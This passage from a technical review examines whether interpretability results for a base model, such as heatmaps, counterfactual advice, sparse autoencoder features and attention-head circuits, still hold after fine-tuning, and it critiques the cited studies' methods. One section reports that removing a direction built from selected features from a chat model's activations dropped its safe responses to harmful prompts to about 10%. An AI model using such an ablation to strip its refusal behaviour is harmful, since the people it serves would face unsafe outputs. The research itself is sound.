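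Both versions used the same image features. For images that both classified correctly, Agarwal made each map by searching for the smallest region whose blurring lowered the score of the correct class, then tested the map by deleting its highest-ranked pixels first. If a map is faithful, deleting these pixels should make the class probability fall quickly. The original version's maps did better on this test by 18.52% on a cars dataset and 5.44% on an occupations dataset, even though the adapted version was more accurate on both.

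Some of the occupation photographs had black patches covering the faces, so the faces gave no information. In these photographs, the most important pixels fell on the patch in 20.45% of photographs of women with the adapted version, compared with 12.50% with the original. For photographs of men, the figures were 29.41% and 21.17%. A developer who had checked the original maps and found little reliance on faces would have needed to check again, even though only one layer had changed.

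The two versions are not fully comparable, because the search for a region balances its size against the class score, which was a similarity between image and text in one version and a probability in the other. The change of scale alone could alter which region the search finds.

Differences from earlier training can also remain after training on the final task. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) fine-tuned two copies of an ImageNet-trained image transformer on photographs of 200 bird species. One copy learned to name the species, while the other supplied image features to a language model that wrote descriptions such as "a black crown and a black beak". Both copies then received the same further training on naming species and reached similar accuracies, 85.7% for the first and 84.7% for the second.

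The attribution maps still differed. With a method that combines attention weights and gradients, 61.4% of the caption-trained copy's attribution fell on the background, compared with 68.5% for the other copy. With attention weights alone, the figures were 56.4% and 61.2%. Slightly more of the caption-trained copy's attribution also fell on annotated body parts. These differences had the same direction across three random seeds, and the background difference also appeared on a dataset of cats and dogs. Explanations can therefore differ noticeably between two networks with the same architecture, the same final training and nearly the same accuracy.

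Kibria and Lafond also conclude that the caption-trained copy's maps were more faithful, but their evidence for this is weaker. The copy's confidence fell faster when they masked the most important regions, and also when they masked the least important ones, so the copy may just have been more sensitive to any masking. Their very small p-values come from pooling 8,646 comparisons between images, although there were only three training runs of each kind.

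### Attributions from one epoch to the next

Comparing two saved versions doesn't show when the attributions changed. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked them over five epochs (passes through the training data) in two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. After each epoch, Dhayalkar computed gradient-times-input scores for the words in the same 500 texts. The drift between successive epochs is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation between the old and new scores, averaged over the texts. Drift is 0 if the words keep the same order of importance.

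Drift fell early in training, and the paper reports that explanations "stabilised" at epoch 3 in every setting. This result is largely guaranteed by the definition, which places stabilisation at the first epoch where the average of two successive drift values is no higher than the run's median drift. Five epochs give four drift values, and if these fall steadily, the rule always selects epoch 3, because the median of four falling values is the average of the middle two. For example, values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a median of 0.75. The first pair averages 0.85 and the second averages 0.75, so the explanations would count as stable at epoch 3 even though the order of importance was still changing a great deal.

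The preprint suggests that stopping near this point can preserve robustness on unfamiliar data, but it reports no experiment on such data. A drafting note left beside the suggestion reads "TODO can perhaps remove this corollary".

In a more useful second experiment, Dhayalkar inserted an artificial word that revealed the label into 80% of the training texts, but into none of the validation texts. The share of attribution on this word peaked around epoch 3, so the attributions exposed the shortcut. The shortcut also lowered DistilBERT's best validation accuracy on the question task from 88.91% to 84.56%, but a developer would normally have only the lower number, which looks acceptable on its own.

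Checking a base model's explanations after fine-tuning requires comparing the adapted model's attributions directly with the base model's. Small drift between neighbouring epochs doesn't show that the explanations still hold, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

### New data with unchanged weights

In the chest X-ray experiment, the images stayed the same and the weights changed. Developers who fine-tune a model usually also apply it to new data, which can shift its attributions even if the weights don't change.

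Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, isolated this second effect. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then applied the unchanged models to X-rays from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding that a model flagged, they calculated how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest:

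E = (share of attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest region covers 60% of the picture and contains 90% of the attribution, E is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If the attribution is spread evenly over the picture, E is 1. Dividing by the region's size matters because the chest fills more of the picture at some hospitals than at others.

At Stanford, the convolutional network's explanations became less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings. Median E fell by 0.230 for an enlarged heart and by 0.193 for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), from typical values of about 1.6. Over all findings together, E shifted by only −0.010, because the mix of findings differed between the hospitals. In Hanoi, explanations became less concentrated for four of the ten findings. For the transformer, overall E at Stanford rose by 0.203.

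The relationship between a plausible heatmap and a correct prediction also changed. Chapagai and colleagues measured how often a correct flag had a higher E than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For the convolutional network, the result was 0.484 at the original hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi. They also built an error detector at the original hospital from the model's confidence and E. Predictions with well-concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong there, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the opposite was true, and including E made the detector worse than using confidence alone. Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings, since E distinguished correct flags from wrong ones at close to chance level within individual findings at both sites. Whatever the cause, the reversal would mislead a developer who applies one rule to all findings.

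A heatmap can also stay the same for a bad reason. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested a DenseNet on X-rays from a hospital that had not supplied its training data. The heatmaps centred on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident, correct detections of pneumothorax and in all eight confident false alarms. According to the paper, the network had learned a typical location, perhaps because many training cases followed the insertion of a catheter on the right side. The numbers are small, but they show why a consistent heatmap shouldn't count as evidence that the network still detects the disease.

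#### Separating the two effects

A developer who has both models and both sets of images can separate the effect of the weights from that of the data. For an average such as E, the total change is

E(adapted, new) − E(base, old) = [E(base, new) − E(base, old)] + [E(adapted, new) − E(base, new)]

The first bracket is the effect of the data and the second is the effect of the weights. Suppose the base model scores 1.60 on old images and 1.40 on new ones, and the adapted model scores 1.55 on the new ones. The effect of the data is −0.20 and the effect of the weights is +0.15, so the total change is only −0.05. A developer who looked only at the total might conclude that little had changed.

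The split isn't unique, because the weights may have a different effect on old images. Also running the adapted model on the old images would show whether they do. If the output layer is new, the base model has no score for the new classes, so the calculation needs a substitute for the base model. A reasonable substitute is the base model with the new output layer and all other layers frozen, which is in effect what Elangovan and Ting used.

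### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations are easier to test than heatmaps. Let f be the base model, x an application that f rejects, and x′ an altered version that f approves. The counterfactual is valid for the adapted model g if g also approves x′. The validity rate is the fraction of counterfactuals that pass this test. The 86.1% from the CADEX study, which tried loan advice on a random forest, is such a rate.

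Advice that is still valid after fine-tuning may no longer be good. If fine-tuning lowers the bank's threshold from 5.00 to 4.50, an applicant who follows advice to reach 5.01 will still be approved but will have done more than necessary. The adapted model may also approve the original application, in which case the applicant needs no advice. It is therefore worth running both x and x′ through g.

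#### A safety margin for a simple model

For advice to survive an update, the suggested point has to be further past the threshold than the update can move its score. In a linear model this distance is easy to calculate. Let the score be w·x, the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a vector Δw of length at most δ, the score at x′ can fall by at most δ‖x′‖. The advice is then certain to remain valid if

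w·x′ − δ‖x′‖ ≥ threshold

Suppose an application consists of income and savings, each in units of €10,000 and each with a weight of 1, and the threshold is 5. An applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 1 scores 3. Raising the income to 3 and the savings to 2 gives exactly 5, but with δ = 0.1 the score could fall by 0.1 × √(3² + 2²), or about 0.36, and the applicant would miss the threshold. Raising the income to 3.4 instead, which is another €4,000, gives a score of 5.4. That score could fall by at most about 0.39, so this advice is safe.

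The main objection to robust counterfactuals is that everyone who receives the advice has to do more, including those who would have been approved without the margin. A large δ also makes some advice unrealistic, and a small one gives little protection.

#### Deep networks

No equally simple formula works for a deep network, because a small change to the weights can have very different effects at different points. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues found that a larger margin isn't a reliable fix either.

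Their results favour searching for a point where the model is confident and its output changes little nearby, rather than taking the nearest approved point and adding a margin. The developer can check a suggested point x′ by making many small changes to it and rejecting it if the score varies a lot or often falls near the threshold. This tests changes to the input as a substitute for changes to the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the suggestion will hold after a particular fine-tuning run.

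A developer who knows roughly what the next update will look like can check more directly. They can fine-tune several copies of the model on different samples of recent data, and give only advice that works on all of them. If advice works on five copies, that is fairly good evidence that it will work on a sixth trained in the same way. It is much weaker evidence that the advice will work after an update that uses data from a new country or a different economic period.

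No margin can protect advice against a deliberate change of policy. If a bank fine-tunes its model because too many borrowers with low savings have defaulted, the adapted model ought to reject some applications that the old one would have approved. The bank must choose between telling earlier applicants that their advice has expired and honouring it under the old model for a fixed period. Better counterfactuals can't settle that choice, because it is about fairness to customers.

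#### Counterfactual images

For images, a counterfactual is an altered picture, such as an X-ray in which the signs of disease become fainter until the classifier's output changes. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) generates such X-rays with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, and derives a heatmap from the differences between the altered versions. In a weight-randomisation test, one form of this heatmap lost its resemblance to the original faster than heatmaps from any other method compared.

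It is good for an explanation to depend this strongly on the weights, but it leaves little reason to expect an old counterfactual image to fit an adapted model. As with a loan application, the first check is to run the old altered image through the new classifier. Even if the decision still changes, a smaller or different alteration might now be enough to change it, and finding one requires generating the image again. When the new data look very different from the old, the developer should also check that the autoencoder can still reconstruct them, because otherwise the altered image will contain errors unrelated to the classifier.

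## Do features identified in the base model keep their meaning?

A dictionary of named SAE features takes much longer to produce than a heatmap, so a developer who has a dictionary for the base model will want to reuse it on the adapted model. To be reusable, the dictionary must describe the adapted model's activations accurately, and each feature's name must match what the feature now responds to. Most experiments have tested only the first requirement, which a dictionary can meet even when many of its names are wrong.

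### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a TopK SAE, which, like the Geneformer SAE, keeps only the k strongest features. In symbols, the feature strengths z and the reconstruction x̂ of an activation x are:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The SAE first subtracts b_dec, a fixed vector that is usually close to the average activation. Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc belongs to one feature and measures how far the rest of the activation points in that row's direction. Adding b_enc gives each feature its own starting level. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, and the decoder adds b_dec back. For a sentence from a French contract, the decoder's output might be b_dec plus 4 times the "legal language" direction, 3 times the "French" direction, and some weaker features. The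 SAEs in *Feature Drift* have 65,536 features, of which 100 are active at a time.

When a developer applies this SAE to an adapted model, its matrices stay the same and only x changes. The SAE always produces 100 feature strengths, even for activations that are nothing like the ones it was trained on.

### Scores for transfer

A simple way to score the reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

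FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many tokens. Variance explained is 1 − FVU. It is 1 if the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, 0 if it does only as well as always outputting the average activation, and negative if it does worse.

A few very large activations can distort this score. If a handful of unusual tokens put 99% of the variance along one direction, an SAE that perfectly reproduces only that direction explains 99% of the variance but captures almost none of the content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore also computes FVU without the direction of greatest variance.

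Researchers also test whether the rest of the network can still use the reconstruction. They replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, run the later layers as usual, and measure the cross-entropy loss of the model's next-token predictions. The loss is in units called nats, and a lower loss means better predictions.

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_orig)

L_orig is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the layer's activations. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the loss recovered is (12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2.0), or 98%. The reconstruction still raises the loss by 0.2 nats, so the model typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability than before. The percentage is so high because zeroing a whole layer ruins a model, so almost any other replacement gives a lower loss.

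The plain difference L_SAE − L_orig, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* calls the splice cost, is harder to misread. It should be measured on the base model too, because the SAE was already imperfect there and only the increase in splice cost after fine-tuning is evidence against the transfer.

### Base dictionaries on chat models

Much of the later work starts from a 2024 experiment on three pairs of base and chat models. The researchers trained one SAE on the middle layer of each model, then swapped the SAEs within each pair. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE gave almost as low a loss on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE did, though with Mistral it needed more active features. The chat version of Mistral had a loss of 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the layer zeroed, so each percentage point of loss recovered equals almost 0.09 nats.

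The swap failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differed unusually strongly. In every pair, it also failed on a small group of very large activations, mostly at the start-of-text marker and at line breaks. These made up less than 1% of activations, but the errors they caused spread through the rest of the network. The researchers therefore left them out of most of their scores, though a developer monitoring a deployed model can't leave them out so easily.

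The researchers repaired Mistral's base SAE by training it further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, 1/160 of the 800 million used for the original training. The repaired SAE did about as well as a chat SAE trained from scratch, this time with the large activations included. However, the researchers didn't check whether the repaired features were still as interpretable. The repair changes W_enc and W_dec, so a feature can move away from the pattern it was named for.

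Galichin and colleagues repeated the test on six newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They also separated the effect of new text from that of new weights. Moving from web text to conversations, with the base model unchanged, raised FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the new kind of text and would have happened without fine-tuning. The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases, and the difference is large when FVU is below 0.35.

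The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models. The true gap may be wider, because the chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data. For the Qwen models, the base SAEs hardly got worse. Galichin and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen's base models had already seen many conversations.

### Code, mathematics and images

A student project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested ready-made SAEs on two models tuned for purposes other than chat, a version of Gemma-2b tuned for Python and a version of Mistral-7B tuned for mathematics. It also measured the cosine similarity between the activations of the base and fine-tuned models, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

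| Model | Cosine similarity to base | Variance explained | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2b, Python | 0.669 | −10.27 | 4.21 |
| Mistral-7B | | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.965 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

For the Python model, the squared error was more than eleven times the variance, so the reconstruction was useless. For the mathematics model, the loss added by splicing in the SAE rose by only 0.01. These results don't establish that Python damages features and mathematics doesn't, because the Python model descended from the chat version of Gemma-2b, on which the 2024 transfer had already failed. Its weights had therefore changed at least twice since the SAE was trained. The project also ran all its tests on the SAEs' original training data. The 0.16 therefore shows only that the SAE still works on familiar text, and whether it works on the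 mathematics problems people use the model for remains untested.

The table also shows that explained variance is a poor guide to how much an SAE raises the loss when spliced into the model. Gemma-2b's SAE explained far more variance than Mistral's (0.97 against 0.68), but it raised the loss more than three times as much.

Dictionaries for image models can fail too. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that after standard fine-tuning of CLIP, the original SAE's FVU rose above 1.0 and about 80% of its concepts disappeared. An FVU above 1.0 means the reconstruction is worse than the average activation. Feature strengths mean little at that point, so the 80% figure does not by itself show that the model lost those concepts. If fine-tuning had only rotated the activations, the SAE would miss every concept even though all of them were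 still present. However, centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores rotation, fell to 0.40 (where 1 is identical), so fine-tuning did more than rotate the activations.

The paper addresses this by penalising the model during fine-tuning for moving its activations away from the base model's. This keeps FVU low, so the old features can be compared before and after fine-tuning. Few developers would choose a training method just to preserve their explanations, but it is an option when those explanations took a lot of work to produce.

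### What changes when the activations look the same

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* shows why cosine similarities above 0.96 are not good evidence that fine-tuning leaves a model's internals nearly unchanged. The study fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks and compared each with the original on held-out examples, using the raw activations and, separately, the feature strengths from an SAE with 262,144 features.

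| Task | Raw, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Feature similarity fell much further than raw activation similarity, especially in the late layer. The paper's introduction gives the lowest value as 0.509 instead of 0.557. Tool calling probably changed least because it had only 50 training examples, while each of the other tasks had 2,000.

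Both measurements can be right. Suppose the base activation is (20, 1, 0) and the adapted one is (20, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 400/401, or about 0.998, because both are dominated by the 20, a component that every activation shares. If b_dec is (20, 0, 0), the SAE subtracts it and is left with (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. One feature has switched off and another has switched on.

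Some of the drop in similarity to 0.557 could be an artefact. These SAEs set a feature to zero when it is below a threshold, so even a random change would switch some features on or off. Without knowing how far a random change of the same size would lower the similarity, it is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects what the model learned. The study's "base" model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the results are for a second round of tuning.

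#### Which features change?

The study also looked for the features that fine-tuning disturbs most. It pushed the base model's activations along each of the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved them, and counted how often each feature switched on or off. A language model then sorted the most affected features into categories by their published descriptions. In layer 22, code features made up 25% of these after training on school mathematics and 40% after training on logical inference, though neither task involves programming.

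These percentages represent five of 20 features and four of 10. The direction of the finding is plausible, but the sample is far too small to show how common such side effects are.

The evidence is weaker still for the further claim that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly affects early layers. This claim is based on a count of 30 affected features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the method takes ten features for each unusual direction it finds, so these counts only mean that it found three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite of the claim, since the features in layer 7 changed slightly less for refusals than for mathematics or inference.

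In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), the change was more concentrated. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on a mathematics dataset, a small subset of features accounted for most of the movement in layer 25. If that is typical, a developer could rank features by how much they moved and recheck the names of the top ones first. The Gemma results are a reason not to limit the recheck to features that sound related to the new task.

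#### Feature drift

Galichin and colleagues argue that chat tuning mostly makes existing features active in different contexts or at different strengths, which they call feature drift. To test this, they ran base and chat models on the same 10 million tokens and picked out those on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were typically 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer.

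On these tokens they calculated two ratios. The explained ratio is the base SAE's squared error in reconstructing the chat activation, divided by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, this range corresponds to about 18 to 67 shared features.

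So the old SAE could describe the new activations reasonably well, but with largely different features. A low intersection ratio could also mean that the SAE describes these tokens badly and picks features almost arbitrarily. Galichin and colleagues dismiss this possibility because overall FVU rose by only 7–9%, but an average over all tokens can hide a poor fit on the 13–17% that changed most. The explained ratio is better evidence against it, but with an error of up to 70% of the distance between the models, the features could easily still be poorly chosen.

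### Is the name still right?

Suppose a researcher named a feature "violence in news reports" after reading fifty passages that activated it in the base model. After chat tuning, the same feature might activate whenever the model is about to refuse a request, including one about tax fraud. The SAE could still reconstruct every activation perfectly, and no transfer score would change, but a reviewer who read the feature's name would think the tax fraud conversation was about violence.

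Galichin and colleagues found something similar in a case study of refusals. Chat models turn down harmful requests, which base models generally don't do. The researchers took one SAE, trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, and ranked its features by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones, first with the base model's activations and then with the chat model's. Only 5 features were in the top 64 both times, so a watchlist of harm-related features made from the base model's top 64 would have had 59 entries that weren't in the chat model's top 64.

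The features selected on the chat model also affected its behaviour more than those selected on the base model. The researchers combined each set of 64 features into a single direction and removed that direction from the chat model's activations while it answered 100 harmful prompts. The share of safe responses fell from 100% to about 10% with the features selected on the chat model, but only to about 70% with those selected on the base model.

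Drift may not be the whole explanation. The base and chat models received the requests in different formats, and the activations came from the last token of each format, so some of the mismatch may be due to the format rather than the weights. The best combination of 64 chat-selected features also had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of that direction's squared length (0.51² = 0.26). The rest might be spread over other old features, or might include something that the base dictionary lacks. Old features are clearly involved in refusals, but the experiment doesn't rule out that chat tuning also created new ones.

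#### Checking a name

A feature's name usually describes when it is active, so the student project recorded each feature's strength on the same tokens in the base and fine-tuned models and calculated the correlation. Over a sample of up to 1,000 ordinary features, the average correlation was 0.958 for the mathematics version of Mistral and 0.39 for the Python version of Gemma. About 10% of the Gemma features still had correlations above 0.8. A failed dictionary can therefore contain some usable features, though no one on the project read examples to check whether their names still fitted.

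The students also compared each feature's direct effect on the model's next-token scores and found an average similarity of 0.952 even for Gemma. They later realised that they had used the same feature directions for both models, so only the final matrix that turns activations into token scores could differ, and fine-tuning had hardly changed it. This similarity therefore doesn't show whether the adapted model still uses the feature.

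A high correlation means the evidence for a name carries over to the texts tested but, as with the frozen "dog fur" feature, not to new kinds of input. Checking the name in a new domain requires collecting the passages from that domain on which the feature is most active in the adapted model and seeing whether the name still describes them. The person judging should also see passages on which the feature is inactive, without being told which are which, because almost any name seems to fit if one looks only at favourable examples. A language model can score the names more quickly, but Heap and colleagues found that such scores can be as high for networks with random weights as for trained ones.

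If a feature's name also describes an effect, such as "makes the model refuse", the developer has to remove the feature in the adapted model and see whether the behaviour changes. Testing 65,536 features this way is not feasible, but a safety argument normally relies on a few dozen.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Even a correctly named feature describes only the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructs. The rest, e = x − x̂, is the residual, which some researchers call dark matter. In the mathematics version of Mistral, the SAE explained 58% of the variance, leaving 42% in the residual. Even if no feature for X was active, X could still be represented in the residual.

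*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the residual can contain structure that a single-layer sparse dictionary is poorly suited to represent, as well as ordinary fitting errors. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels et al. (2025) studied the part of the residual that can't be predicted linearly from the activation. It contained fewer features that the dictionary had not yet learned than the rest of the residual did, but still caused a proportional share of the extra loss when reconstructions replaced activations. A bigger dictionary would therefore probably not remove this part of the residual.

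Fine-tuning can leave traces in the residual, the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, presented at ICML 2026, tested whether activations reveal if a given document was in a model's fine-tuning data. Researchers split each activation into reconstruction and residual and trained a separate detector on each. In controlled tests on Pythia language models, the reconstruction lost some of the signal, and the residual contained much of what was lost. Detectors did better on the residual than on the reconstruction in ten combinations of model and SAE, from six families of architecture. Differences in document length, word frequencies or the size of the activations didn't explain the pattern.

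This matters most to developers who use SAE features to remove something, such as private data that a model memorised. They could switch off every relevant feature and still leave evidence of it in the residual. The same may not be true of more complex behaviours, because a harmful habit has to be strong enough to affect the output, while a faint trace may be enough for a model to recognise a document it was trained on.

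Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, tried to measure how much of an adapter's effect the base model's SAEs miss. He subtracted Gemma-2-9B's activations from those of versions with LoRA adapters, and passed the differences through Google's SAEs for the base model. At all six layers and all four ranks tested, the error was between 1.13 and 2.46 times the length of the difference, which is worse than the error of exactly 1 that outputting zero would have given.

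The test is unfair because those SAEs were trained on whole activations, and a difference between two activations looks nothing like a whole one. Even when no feature is active, the SAE still outputs its decoder bias, b_dec, which doesn't belong in the reconstruction of a difference. This bias could explain why the error was largest in layer 5, where the differences were smallest. It would be fairer to reconstruct both activations and compare SAE(x_adapted) − SAE(x_base) with the true difference, because b_dec then cancels out.

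New SAEs that Prasanth K trained on the differences themselves did much better, with errors of 0.34 to 0.65, so the adapter's effect has structure that a dictionary can learn. Their features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with the closest feature in the base dictionary. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would score about 0.067, so these features resemble the old ones hardly more than random directions would. Prasanth K treats the similarity as slightly above chance, but he puts chance at about 0, which is the expected value for a single random pair. Either the adapter uses new directions, or many of the new SAEs' features stayed close to their random starting values. Methods such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models at once, are better suited to finding what is new.

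### Filters in vision networks

Researchers often name the filters of a convolutional network directly, without an SAE. There is then no reconstruction to score, and the only question is whether the filter still responds to the same thing. Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas, in *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, followed the filters of three ImageNet networks while fine-tuning them on photographs of animals (AwA2), pictures of scenes such as bedrooms and forests (15-Scene), and fruits and vegetables on a plain white background (Fruits). After each pass through the data, they measured the distance between each filter's response and its response in the original network. These are the averages, where 0 would mean no change:

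| Network | Animals | Scenes | Fruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.345 | 0.330 | 0.921 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.436 | 0.576 | 0.796 |
| ResNet50 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.749 |

The filters changed most on the fruit pictures. Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues reason that naming fruits is closer to ImageNet's task than naming scenes is, so they conclude that the look of the new images matters more than the type of task. The conclusion is plausible, but they also trained the fruit networks with a learning rate ten times higher than the others. A higher learning rate moves the weights further whatever the pictures look like, so we can't tell from the table whether the images or the learning rate caused the larger change.

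The effect of depth is more convincing because it appears within each network. Early layers stayed closer to the original than late ones, which fits the pattern in Gemma 3 1B. A label from the base model is therefore more likely to still be right for an edge detector near the input than for an object detector near the output, even if the developer froze neither layer.

The researchers also looked at what individual filters responded to. Before fine-tuning, one filter in a middle layer of ResNet50 responded to the onion in a picture. During training on the fruit pictures, its response gradually shifted to the white background. They show only a few such filters, so it isn't clear how common this was. The fine-tuned ResNet50 classified 99% of the test pictures correctly, so accuracy didn't reveal the change, as with the chest X-ray heatmaps.

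## Does the adapted model still compute its answers the same way?

Even if every feature of a base model keeps its meaning after fine-tuning, the adapted model may combine them differently. A circuit found in the base model may still work after fine-tuning but no longer explain everything the adapted model does on the same task. Most experiments have tested only whether the circuit still works.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

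The components in a circuit are usually attention heads, several of which work side by side in each attention block. Suppose a model reads "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the" and continues with "apple". To find out which heads matter, researchers use activation patching:

1. Run the model on this prompt and record the probability of "apple", say 0.60.
2. Run it on a second prompt with other boxes and objects, and save every head's output.
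3. Run the first prompt again, but replace one head's output with its saved output from the second prompt.
4. Record the new probability of "apple". If it is 0.15, the relative change is (0.15 − 0.60) / 0.60 = −0.75, so the head normally carries something the answer depends on.

Path patching is a finer version of patching that replaces only what one head passes to one other component. Researchers start with the heads that affect the output directly, then look for the heads that affect those, working back towards the input.

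One can also draw a circuit as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A large model has too many edges to patch one at a time, so edge attribution patching estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in activation by a gradient, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes.

The next step is to test the circuit as a whole. Let F(M) be the model's accuracy, and F(C) its accuracy when every head outside the circuit outputs only its average value. Then

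faithfulness = F(C) / F(M)

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where K is any group of heads in the circuit. If the circuit contains everything relevant, switching off K should harm the circuit and the whole model equally. If the circuit drops to 0% but the whole model still gets 40% right, then heads outside the circuit can do K's job.

### One circuit in four models

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave the first strong evidence that a circuit can carry over to an adapted model. They compared Llama-7B with three adapted versions: Vicuna, tuned on conversations; Goat, tuned on arithmetic with LoRA; and FLoat, tuned on the same arithmetic without LoRA. The task was the box puzzle above with seven boxes, so guessing gives 14% accuracy. They found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama and ran the same 72 heads alone in each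 adapted model.

| Model | Whole model | Llama's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0–1%, so the old circuit still works. But faithfulness includes the accuracy Llama already had. Goat's arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points. The old circuit alone reproduces only 7 of those points, and the other 9 depend on heads outside it.

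Prakash and colleagues also tested what the heads do. The circuit finds the position of the right box in the list, passes it along, and uses it to fetch the object. To check this, they took the outputs of the position heads from a prompt that asked about the third box and inserted them while the model processed a prompt that asked about the first. The model then tended to name the third object. The heads had the same roles in all four models.

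#### Locating the improvement

To find the source of the gain, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran the same prompt through Goat and Llama and replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama with those from Goat. If Llama's accuracy rises, the inserted outputs carry the improvement. Inserting the outputs of the "Value Fetcher" heads, which fetch the object, raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's. Inserting the outputs of the heads that pass the position along also raised accuracy considerably. The result for FLoat was similar.

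Prakash and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from the Value Fetchers using positional information better. However, these heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs in Goat already reflect any improvement in earlier layers. The experiment shows that the gain is present in the Value Fetchers' outputs, but not that their own weights produced it. Copying only those heads' weights from Goat into Llama would test that more directly.

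### Is the new circuit the old one with extra heads?

Prakash and colleagues searched for Goat's circuit from scratch and found 175 heads. Only 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit appear in the same group in Goat, although they describe Goat's circuit as roughly a superset of Llama's. The other 18 include 13 of the 40 Value Fetchers, but most of the highly influential heads remained.

The difference in size also comes partly from the method. Patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, so the researchers chose to start with 90 heads in Llama and 200 in Goat, then removed those that contributed little. Starting with 200 heads in Llama might have produced a larger circuit there too. Running only Goat's 175 heads in Llama gave 77% accuracy, higher than the full Llama model, so some of the apparently new heads could probably help with the task before fine-tuning.

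Later work on a smaller model supports the main finding. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the right answer is the name that hasn't been repeated. They measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the repeated one. The original circuit accounted for about 81% of the new circuit's margin after three epochs and about 98% after a hundred. Existing heads performed their original functions more strongly, and most new heads duplicated functions that other heads already performed.

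Individual heads can still change roles. Before fine-tuning, one head in GPT-2 was a backup that copied the right name only when researchers disabled the main heads. After three epochs of fine-tuning, it copied the name in normal use, and its contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The circuit as a whole still worked the same way, but the old description of that head was no longer correct.

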